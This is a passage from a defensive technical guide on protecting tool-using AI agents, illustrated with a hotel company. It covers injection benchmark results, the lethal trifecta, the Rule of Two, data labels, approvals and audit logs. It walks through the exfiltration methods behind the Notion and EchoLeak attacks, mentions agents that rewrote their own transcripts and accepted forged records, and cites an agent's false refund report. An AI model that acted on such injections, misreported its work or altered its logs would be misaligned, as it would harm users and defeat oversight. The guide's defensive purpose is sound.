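Fable 5.1's row mostly measures the older Claude Opus 4.8, because a safety classifier sent about 64% of the requests to that model. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These attacks still matter to a company that uses Fable 5.1, because it gets the same fallback.

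Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real conditions, because real attackers rarely know the exact task and may be detected if they try repeatedly. How much the probes help depends on the number of attempts. They cut Fable 5.1's successful attempts by more than three quarters, but protected only two more scenarios from an attacker with 200 tries.

### Whether better models are enough

The optimistic view is that models and detectors are becoming good enough to make the risk manageable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it used Anthropic's "auto mode". This mode combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Without auto mode, the attack success rate was 3.7%.

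Fable 5.1 did equally well in auto mode, where no attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate of these attacks would probably be below 0.3%. However, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. The result is good evidence of protection against attacks already in circulation, but weaker evidence of protection against attacks designed to beat auto mode.

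Willison takes the opposite view, that only structural limits count as protection. A detector that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If protection against SQL injection failed that often, attackers would break into systems within moments. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also said prompt injection may never be fully solved. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4.

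Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, so a more capable model isn't enough protection by itself. But structural limits cause smaller losses with stronger models, as CaMeL's results with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 show, so a company can benefit from better models without depending on their resistance to attacks.

The choice should depend on how much harm a single successful attack would do. An agent that only summarises email for staff, and can't open guest profiles or send anything, could reasonably rely on a resistant model with a detector. The worst likely result is a misleading summary, which staff can check against the original messages. If the same agent can also read passport numbers and send email, one success in a thousand attempts could expose guests' data permanently. For that agent, the hotel company should use a reader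 with fixed types and plans written in advance, and accept that staff will have to handle some requests.

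## When tools are combined in one session

A tool's risk class describes what the tool returns, but not what the agent can do with the result. For example, `read_guest_profile` puts a guest's details in the context. Whether a stranger can get them depends on what else the agent reads and calls during the same session, which lasts until the software clears that context. Model Context Protocol points out that the risk of an email search likewise depends on the other tools in the session.

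MCP makes risky combinations of tools easy to assemble, because users connect servers from different developers and no developer sees the whole set. Researchers demonstrated the risk with a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The calendar server correctly returned an event's description, but an attacker had written instructions in it that the agent could carry out with the other tool.

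### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

The untrusted content contains the attacker's instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the external communication sends that data to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

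The hotel company's six tools can form 15 pairs, six of which complete the trifecta. `read_guest_profile`, `get_reservations` and `read_inbox` each return private data mixed with text that outsiders wrote, so each completes the trifecta when paired with a tool that can send data outside the company. `search_web` can do this through its search terms, so removing `send_email` would not make the agent safe.

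A single server can also provide all three capabilities. Willison gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish text in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

### Data theft in Notion and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In September 2025 Notion, which makes note-taking and document software, released agents that had all three capabilities. Schneier's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* describes a demonstrated attack on them. The attacker used white text on a white background to hide instructions in a PDF. These instructed the agent to collect the names and revenue of a company's clients, add them to a web address that the attacker controlled, and pass that address to the search tool. The attacker's server could then record the data. A search tool that most people would class as read-only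 was enough to send the data out, without an email tool.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's mail and files, had a similar flaw, called EchoLeak. Aim Security, which found the flaw, disclosed in June 2025 that an attacker could exploit it by sending the user a single email. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with private material. Instructions in the email then got the model to put private data into the address of an image. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

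### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find some other reliable check. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

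| Properties | Example agent | How the developer restricts the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it has constructed itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that fills in forms and visits any website | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information |
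| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | Software filters out data from untrusted authors |

The hotel's support agent needs both A, because guests write to it, and B, because it has to look up their bookings, so the hotel has to restrict C. It could allow the agent to send email only to addresses already on file, or have a receptionist approve each message.

An agent may also change from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web may still be in its context at that point, but it can't make the agent send anything out.

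Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while property C also includes changes such as deleting a file. Willison soon added that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data, and objected that a diagram in the original article marked this combination, A and C, as safe (also posted on Hacker News as simonw). Suppose a hotel agent reads public reviews and posts replies. A hostile review could get it to publish a link to a fake booking site in the hotel's name.

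The objection is right, and Meta claims less than the word "safe" suggests. It presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an answer, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also doesn't cover the leaks in Baek and colleagues' tests, where nobody had planted any instructions.

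### Labels that follow the data

The Rule of Two restricts what an agent could do in a session, but an agent with all three properties might finish many sessions without reading a stranger's text. Labels let software respond to what the agent has actually read.

Each tool result carries the two labels introduced earlier, one for privacy and one for trust. The software keeps the same two labels for the session and updates them after every call:

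- The session becomes private once it contains any private result.
- The session becomes untrusted once it contains any untrusted result.

Neither label changes back during the session, because the model can use anything in its context when it writes its next call. Before each outward action, ordinary code makes two checks:

1. **Privacy:** May the recipient see everything private that the session has read?
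2. **Trust:** Is the session still free of untrusted text?

If either answer is no, the code blocks the call or asks a person. A rule based only on the trifecta would be looser because it would stop an action only when the session was both private and untrusted. The stricter rule also covers the hostile review, because the session becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads it.

### The same three calls in two orders

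Suppose a receptionist types, "Email Yuki Tanaka her check-in time, and find out when the museum opens tomorrow." The agent can do the two jobs in either order. To keep the example simple, suppose that `read_guest_profile` returns only a verified email address and a check-in time set by staff, so its result is private but trusted. The session starts as public and trusted:

| Order | Call | Check before the call | Session's labels afterwards |
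|---|---|---|---|
| Search first | `search_web` | Passes | Public, untrusted |
| | `read_guest_profile` | Not an outward action | Private, untrusted |
| | `send_email` | Fails on trust | Private, untrusted |
| Profile first | `read_guest_profile` | Not an outward action | Private, trusted |
| | `send_email` | Passes | Private, trusted |
| | `search_web` | Fails on privacy | Private, trusted |

When the agent searches the web first, the email passes the privacy check because Yuki is allowed to see her own details. The trust check stops it because a web page could have contained instructions to add a link to a fake payment page.

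In the profile-first order, the email goes out before the agent reads any untrusted text. The search then fails because its terms might contain something from the profile. "Museum opening hours" is harmless, but the labels describe the session, not the search terms. Code could check the terms for Yuki's email address, but it might miss a paraphrase or an encoded copy.

The best solution here is to email Yuki first and run the search in a separate session that never contained her profile. Kolluri and colleagues designed an agent that similarly considers both the task and the security policy when it plans its next step. They also measured how many consequential actions an agent can take without human approval, which shows a benefit of good planning that a count of completed tasks would not show.

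The rule above doesn't check reads, and a hostile page could tell the agent to open a different guest's profile. The task credential described earlier blocks that read by limiting the agent to one guest.

### The MCP proposal for labels on results

MCP's existing hints describe a tool, not the data in a particular result, so a hint on `read_inbox` can't distinguish a colleague's message from a stranger's. Dumbris (2026) also points out in *MCP Tool Annotations* that `openWorldHint` covers both reading untrusted input and sending data out, which are different risks. A proposed `egressHint` would mark only tools that can send data out.

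A broader proposal, SEP-1913, would let servers label the data they return. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* attributes the proposal to Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. According to Morrow's (2025) summary on the page for *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, the labels would show whether a result is sensitive or private, whether it comes from the open world, whether it shows signs of malicious activity, and where it came from. A server could label each item in a mixed result separately, so a mailbox search could mark only messages from strangers as untrusted.

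The proposal also includes rules for combining labels. As Dumbris describes them, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes/no label stays on once any result has set it, and the list of sources grows as data passes between contexts. Hosts could then, for example, block open-world tools once a session has read private data.

None of this is part of MCP yet. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new annotations in the July version, and the charter lists SEP-1913 as a draft. Model Context Protocol's index, which has entries up to October 2026, does not list SEP-1913 as accepted or final.

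The next version is due on 30 March 2027, but the proposal will probably not be in it. Model Context Protocol's November roadmap doesn't list trust and sensitivity labels as a priority. It includes work on annotations for tool results, but those concern the content's intended audience and priority. Older proposals now also need a sponsor before their next formal review. Under the protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant, although it can return if someone sponsors it.

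In the meantime, developers can experiment with Python code that a contributor, kapil8811, submitted in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The code attaches the labels, passes them along a chain of tools and checks them against a policy. Its examples include a clinic server with eight labelled tools.

Adopting the standard would not remove the need to trust the server, because a server that misdescribes its tools could also mislabel their results. The hotel company doesn't have to wait for the standard, because it controls its own host software and can use its own list of risk classes to label each result when it arrives.

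### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks both labels and checks tool calls against a fixed policy. It also tries to keep the context's labels from rising unnecessarily.

When a tool returns private or untrusted data, FIDES can store the result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
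- It can have a separate model with no tools answer a question about it, in a restricted format.
- It can read the whole variable, and the context then takes on the variable's labels.

FIDES builds on the separate reader described in the previous section. Unlike CaMeL, which writes a complete program before it starts, FIDES chooses one step at a time, so it can respond to what it learns. However, its session becomes more restricted if it reads something untrusted. On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues found that selectively hiding data increased the range of tasks an agent could complete securely.

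For the receptionist's request, the software could store the museum's web page in a variable and have the separate model return only the opening time, so the page's text would never enter the main context.

### SEAgent

SEAgent attaches its labels to tools rather than to each result. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give every tool five:

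| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | Local, external or physical |
| Action | Read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity of the operation | Low, moderate or high |
| Trust in the result | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Privacy of the result | General or personal |

SEAgent records which tools the agent has called and how information could have passed between them. Before each new call, it checks this record against a list of policies. Depending on the policy that matches, SEAgent blocks the call, allows it or asks the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

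Two of the policies in the experiments matter most for the hotels. One blocks a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read unfiltered external content. The other blocks the email tool after the agent has used a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data.

The second policy would be too strict for the hotels, because it would stop the agent from emailing guests about their own bookings. Ji and colleagues let companies add conditions, such as a check that the recipient's address belongs to a trusted domain.

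The two policies also leave a gap. If the company labels `search_web` as a read, neither policy stops the agent from reading a guest's profile and then putting the passport number in a search. The attack on Notion used this route. Another policy could close the gap, but SEAgent allows anything that no policy forbids, so somebody has to anticipate the problem first. Blocking any outward action that no policy permits would be a safer default.

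In Ji and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. None succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions, even in tests where up to 80% had succeeded without protection. These results are stronger evidence than similar scores for a detector would be, because ordinary code checks the policies and an attacker would have to find a missing policy or a wrong label.

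To measure the effect on legitimate work, the researchers used API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. They tested SEAgent without its memory on tasks rewritten as single requests, and with its memory on the original conversations. The table shows the share of tool calls and arguments that were correct:

| Tools needed | Single request, unprotected | Single request, SEAgent | Conversation, unprotected | Conversation, SEAgent |
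|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 66.67% | 77.78% |

Ji and colleagues describe the overall fall in the conversations, from 72.97% to 68.29%, as modest. But it was concentrated in tasks with two tools, where a net of nearly a quarter of the calls went from right to wrong.

SEAgent raised only two false alarms in the single-request tests. In both, the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would prevent these false alarms, but it would also remove the protection against injections in its pages, which anyone can edit.

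Ji and colleagues' results depend on the assumption that the tools come from a trusted software kit, so their labels describe what they do. A model labelled the tools, and people corrected the labels. The assumption fits a company that writes its own servers better than someone who installs servers from a public registry, where many hints are missing and some are wrong.

They also assume that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker misleads it. But the policies don't check the cause, so the one on personal data would block a careless email as well as a malicious one.

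### When labels only rise

The main cost of session labels is that most sessions soon become restricted. Three of the hotel company's five reading tools normally return data that is both private and untrusted. If each call were equally likely to use any of the five, the chance that a session had both labels after n calls would be:

1 − 0.4ⁿ

This is 60% after one call, 84% after two and 94% after three. The agent would then need permission for almost every email, including harmless ones.

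The simplest remedy is to start a new session for each task. The software must clear both the context and the labels. Ji and colleagues point out that if it keeps both, a web search in one request can block a later, unrelated request for a photo. They add that if it clears only the labels, a web page can plant an instruction to grant access "on next request", and the software will have no record that the session contains untrusted text.

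SEAgent therefore clears both after each request. It keeps earlier messages and tool results in a separate store, and a model selects the ones the next request needs. The software copies them back unchanged and restores the record of where they came from. The hotel agent could then remember a guest's email from yesterday, but the email would still count as untrusted.

A company can also lower a label in a controlled way, but code should always do this, not the model. Code could remove the private fields from a booking and mark the remaining room type as public. It could also accept an opening time from an untrusted page if the value is a valid time. A valid time may still be false, so this makes sense for museum hours but not for deciding whether to release a room.

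Narrower tools reduce the need for either remedy. If `get_reservations` omitted the fields that guests fill in, it would return private but trusted data, and a session could use it without becoming fully restricted.

### Human approval

When a check fails, the software can ask a person instead of blocking the call. This works best when requests are rare. In Shavit's test, the audit that exempted local reads blocked at least one call in 23.2% of attack-free tasks. If a hotel had 200 tasks a day and staff had to approve calls in the same share of them, they would get at least 46 requests daily. If one request in 5,000 came from an attacker, staff would approve harmless calls for more than three months, on average, before they saw a dangerous one, and by then few would still read each request closely.

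Complaints about MCP's consent requests suggest that people tire of frequent prompts. Model Context Protocol says that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. This shows that people dislike and avoid the prompts, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they approve.

According to Model Context Protocol, no MCP client shows a tool's annotations in its approval requests, so users have to judge a call without knowing its risk. SEAgent shows the user the path the information took and a short explanation of the policy. For the hotel agent, a useful request would show the recipient, the exact text, and that the agent has read a web page since the receptionist gave the instruction.

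SEAgent blocks the call by default, but the user can allow it once or always allow the same pattern. Always allowing a pattern reduces future requests, but a tired user can create a permanent exception by mistake. The hotel company could let receptionists approve single calls and leave permanent exceptions to the people who maintain the policies.

Some tasks run when nobody is available to approve them. Meta acknowledges that approval may be disruptive or ineffective for background tasks, and hopes that other AI systems can eventually do some of the supervising. For now, if an email arrives at 3 am and the agent's reply fails a check, the software could send a fixed acknowledgement and hold the reply for the morning shift to review.

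### Limits on destinations

Restricting where data can go needs less human attention. Willison notes that companies usually fixed this kind of flaw by closing the route that carried the data out. This can stop the attacker from receiving anything, although the model may still follow injected instructions.

For `send_email`, code can take the recipient's address from the booking and ignore any address the model supplies. A misled agent could then send Yuki's details only to Yuki. It could still add a harmful link to the message, so the company also needs to check links or use a fixed template.

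Web addresses need more care because the address itself can contain stolen data, so Meta's travel assistant may open only addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. A list of approved websites gives less protection if one of those sites will fetch other addresses on request, as the Microsoft service used in EchoLeak did.

Calls that appear to stay inside the company can also carry data out. Adding a note to one of the hotel company's bookings is an outward action if the guest can read the note online. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a security setting in ChatGPT, similarly advises administrators to enable an app's write actions only if they are confident that an attacker can't see the effects.

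Lockdown Mode restricts where data can be sent by turning off features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and it began to reach personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An injected instruction to put private data in a web address would send nothing to the attacker's server. The setting also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads.

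OpenAI acknowledges that the setting has limits. An injection can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. Data can still leave through apps that administrators keep enabled or through unforeseen combinations of features. Search results may also be missing or stale. OpenAI doesn't consider the setting necessary for most users.

The hotel company could make the same trade-off for only part of its work. In sessions that contain guest data, `search_web` could use cached pages from an index the company runs, so the search terms would stay within its own systems. Cached pages are acceptable for directions to a museum, but tonight's train times need a live search in a separate session.

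`get_exchange_rate` can stay enabled throughout the session. Its only arguments are two currency codes from a list of about 180, so each call can carry at most about 15 bits of information. A passport number with two letters and seven digits contains about 33 bits, so a misled agent would need at least three calls to encode one, and only the rate provider would see those calls.

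## Audit logs: what to record for each class

An audit log is a record of who did what, when, and with whose permission. A company can use one to notice that an agent is misbehaving, work out afterwards what happened, and prove it to a customer or regulator. Google recommends auditable logs so that operators can detect rogue actions or disclosures and take corrective measures. But a log can't prevent a disclosure, because the wrong guest may have read the passport number before the entry is written.

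The agent's own account is no substitute for a log, as the refund agent's false report in Baek and colleagues' tests showed.

### The minimum record

OpenAI's August 2026 guide lists six things to collect at a minimum. Here they are for an email that the hotel company's agent sends to a guest:

| What to collect | Example |
|---|---|
| Initiating principal (whoever started the work), agent identity and task | Receptionist 17, the support agent, task 881 |
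| Relevant context and policy, with sensitive content minimised or redacted | The booking's identifier, and the rule that guests may receive their own details |
| Tool action and destination | `send_email`, to the address on file |
| Required approvals and enforcement decisions | Allowed, no approval needed |
| Action result and material effect | The mail server accepted one message |
| Correlation with existing security telemetry | An identifier that also appears in the mail server's log |

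The company should log blocked calls too. Responders need to distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. At level 4 of AWS's maturity scale, alarms go off when authorisation fails or when invalid arguments suddenly become common.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires each log entry to show who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out and under whose authority. It also requires separating the user from the agent that acts for the user. If a tool runs under a shared service account, the credential identifies only that account, so the server should take the identities of the user and the agent from the task token.

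### Extra fields for each class

OpenAI's list is the same for every tool. The additions below are not a published standard, but follow from each class's primary risk:

| Class | What to add | What an investigator can then find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public-data tool | Source, the source's own timestamp, retrieval time, version | Whether the result was stale when the agent used it |
| Private-data tool | Fields returned, whose record it was, purpose | Who received a particular guest's passport number, and why |
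| Shared-store tool | Tenant scope in force, every table read, tenants found in the result | Whether one hotel's data reached another |
| Untrusted-content tool | Sender or web address, a hash of the text, the session's labels | Which text could have misled the agent, and what the agent did next |

For example, a guest may complain that the hotel quoted the wrong price in yen. If the log records the exchange rate and its timestamps, staff can tell whether the rate was out of date or the agent miscalculated.

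For a shared store, recording which tables a query reads is as important as recording the tenant. In an early version of Baig and colleagues' system, developers wrote joins between tables as free text, and the log recorded only the main table. A query could therefore read the shared guest registry without a tenant filter, and the log would not show that it had read the registry at all. The later version records every joined table automatically.

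Logging a hash of untrusted content lets the company search for other sessions that read an identical email, but the search will miss copies that differ by even one character.

### A sample entry

Suppose the Harbour's receptionist asks who is arriving on Friday, and the agent calls `get_reservations`. The tool server could write this entry:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T14:02:11Z",
  "trace_id": "7c1d0a52e94b4f0e8a36b1f2c05d7e19",
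  "parent_id": "a1b2c3d4e5f60718",
  "task_id": "task-902",
  "principal": "receptionist-17",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "purpose": "list_arrivals",
  "tool": "get_reservations",
  "arguments": { "arrival_date": "2026-12-11" },
  "decision": "allow",
  "policy": "reservations-v14",
  "approval": "not_required",
  "tenant_scope": ["harbour"],
  "tenants_returned": ["harbour"],
  "tables": ["reservations"],
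  "fields_returned": ["guest_name", "room", "notes"],
  "rows": ["R-5521:v3", "R-5530:v1"],
  "outsider_text_in": ["guest_name", "notes"],
  "previous_hash": "9c1e...b7"
}
```

The entry doesn't contain the guest's name or any notes. `R-5521:v3` refers to the third version of a booking, so an investigator with the right permission can look up what the agent read if the booking system keeps old versions.

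`tenant_scope` comes from the verified token, and the server works out `tenants_returned` from the rows it returns. The two should always match. Baig and colleagues warn that if a reused database connection still has another customer's permissions, the audit trail will not show it. Checking the rows would reveal the problem, because the other customer would appear in `tenants_returned`.

### Joining the entries with a trace identifier

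A single tool call can leave entries in three logs, none of which is complete:

| Log | What it shows best | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's request and what the agent had read | What happened inside the database |
| Tool server | The permission, the decision and the fields returned | Why the model made the call |
| Database | The query that ran | The person behind the server's account |

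A trace identifier is a random number that all three logs share, which lets an investigator put the entries together:

1. When the receptionist's request arrives, the host creates the identifier and logs it with the request.
2. The host attaches it to each tool call, outside the arguments, so the model doesn't have to copy it correctly.
3. The server writes it in its own entry and adds it to the database query as a comment.
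4. The database logs the query together with the comment.

The combined record can reveal errors that no single log would show. With the misrouted responses in the TypeScript kit, for example, the server's entry might look correct, and only the host's log would show that the Station received the Harbour's rows.

MCP supports this method but doesn't require it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the July specification, reserves three keys in a request's metadata for tracing: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. If a client includes them, their values must follow the formats of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. For the sample call, the first would be:

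```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1d0a52e94b4f0e8a36b1f2c05d7e19-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01"
}
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the step that made the call, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the trace.

The proposal behind these keys documented what some MCP software already did, but developers may still have to link the keys to a tracing system themselves. For example, the official Ruby kit passes the keys through unchanged and leaves the linking to the developer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

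Other changes in the July version make a shared identifier more useful. The protocol no longer has a session header that servers could use to group calls. It also deprecates the feature servers use to send log messages to clients, although that feature will keep working for at least twelve months. The Agentic AI Foundation lists OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and logs, as one replacement.

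A trace identifier doesn't prove who made a call, because a faulty or hostile client can send any value. The client's name in the metadata is equally unreliable, and under the Model Context Protocol, software should not use it for security decisions. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save space, which is enough for finding slow queries, but an audit log must record every call.

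When one agent passes work to another, both need to log it. *SARC* requires the coordinating agent's trace to include the other agent's full record of who acted and with what authority, because a summary such as "the agent decided X" doesn't show whether someone else delegated the decision.

### Protecting the log from changes

An agent should not be able to edit the log that people will use to investigate it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line agents that stored their transcripts in files their own tools could modify. Two rewrote their transcripts in a bypass mode. All three also accepted a forged record when they resumed a session and treated it as a message from the user, so an editable transcript also allows prompt injection. The hotel company should have the host and servers send their log entries to a separate system that the agent cannot access.

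Chained hashes can reveal later changes to a log. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must also recalculate every later hash to hide the change. If the company regularly copies the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators can't change, it can detect even a full recalculation. The chain doesn't prevent tampering or show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

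### The log as a store of private data

Saving every prompt and tool result is the easiest way to make a log complete, but it creates another store of private data, which may hold many copies of the same data. If an agent reads a passport number in the second of ten steps, the number will be in that step's tool result and in the next eight prompts.

OpenAI advises keeping references and details of decisions, while minimising and protecting content. It warns that prompts and context can help explain an action but may create privacy obligations. Each way of limiting the content makes some investigations harder:

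| Remedy | How it protects people | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| References instead of content | The log contains no guest details | The original may have changed or disappeared |
| Redaction before storage | Staff who read the log don't see the values removed | It may be impossible to confirm exactly what leaked |
| Separate access to content | Few people can read it | Someone has to approve access, which takes time in an emergency |
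| Short retention | Old data can't leak | Evidence may be gone before anyone discovers the incident |

References work well for the hotel company's own bookings if it keeps old versions. Saved copies work better for web pages because an attacker can remove the hostile text after the agent has read it, and copying a public page usually poses little risk to privacy. Emails are the hardest case because they may contain both a guest's secrets and an attacker's instructions. The company could keep encrypted copies for a short time and require a second person's approval to open one.

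If the software redacts each passport number by replacing it with a hash, an investigator can still see when the same number appears in two entries. However, an ordinary hash doesn't hide a short value. A passport number with two letters and seven digits has 6.76 billion possible values, which a modern graphics card can hash in seconds. The company should use a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret, and store that secret separately from the log.

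The right retention period depends on how long incidents take to discover. Asana found its bug 34 days after releasing its MCP server, so a company in the same position that kept logs for 30 days would have lost the first few days of evidence. One compromise is to keep the content of each entry briefly and the rest for longer. The hash chain should then include only a keyed hash of the content, so that the company can delete the content without breaking the chain.

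Investigators who use an AI agent to search the logs should still treat any saved emails and web pages as untrusted. An instruction in that content might mislead the investigating agent even if it failed to mislead the support agent.

### Legal duties in the EU

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

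Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for companies that use such systems. Both rules allow exceptions under other laws, particularly data protection law. Providers must also explain to companies that use their systems how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them:

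| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on technical standards being ready.

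An agent that answers hotel guests is probably not high-risk under these rules, but one that screens the hotel's job applicants probably is. EU data protection law can apply to both and limits how long a company may keep personal data in its logs.

### Evidence on how often logs are usable

There is no good measurement of how many companies keep logs that could support an investigation of an agent. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. They cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only 21% of companies reported a mature governance model for autonomous agents. Deloitte considers audit trails essential to such governance, but the figure doesn't show how many of the other companies keep logs.

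*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes an older study of 110 open-source machine learning applications, in which deployment code had the fewest logging statements and training code had the most. This suggests that logging is weakest once software is in use, but the results may not apply to agents, and the number of statements doesn't show whether the logs are useful.

A company can at least test its own logs. OpenAI recommends response drills that include an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The hotel company could run such a drill with the invented guests it planted in each hotel's records. One employee would have the agent email an invented guest's details to a test address. A colleague with access only to the logs would then try to work out who made the request, which rule allowed it, what data left and where it went. The company could repeat the exercise with a log entry near the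 end of the retention period to check whether the entry's references still lead to the original records.
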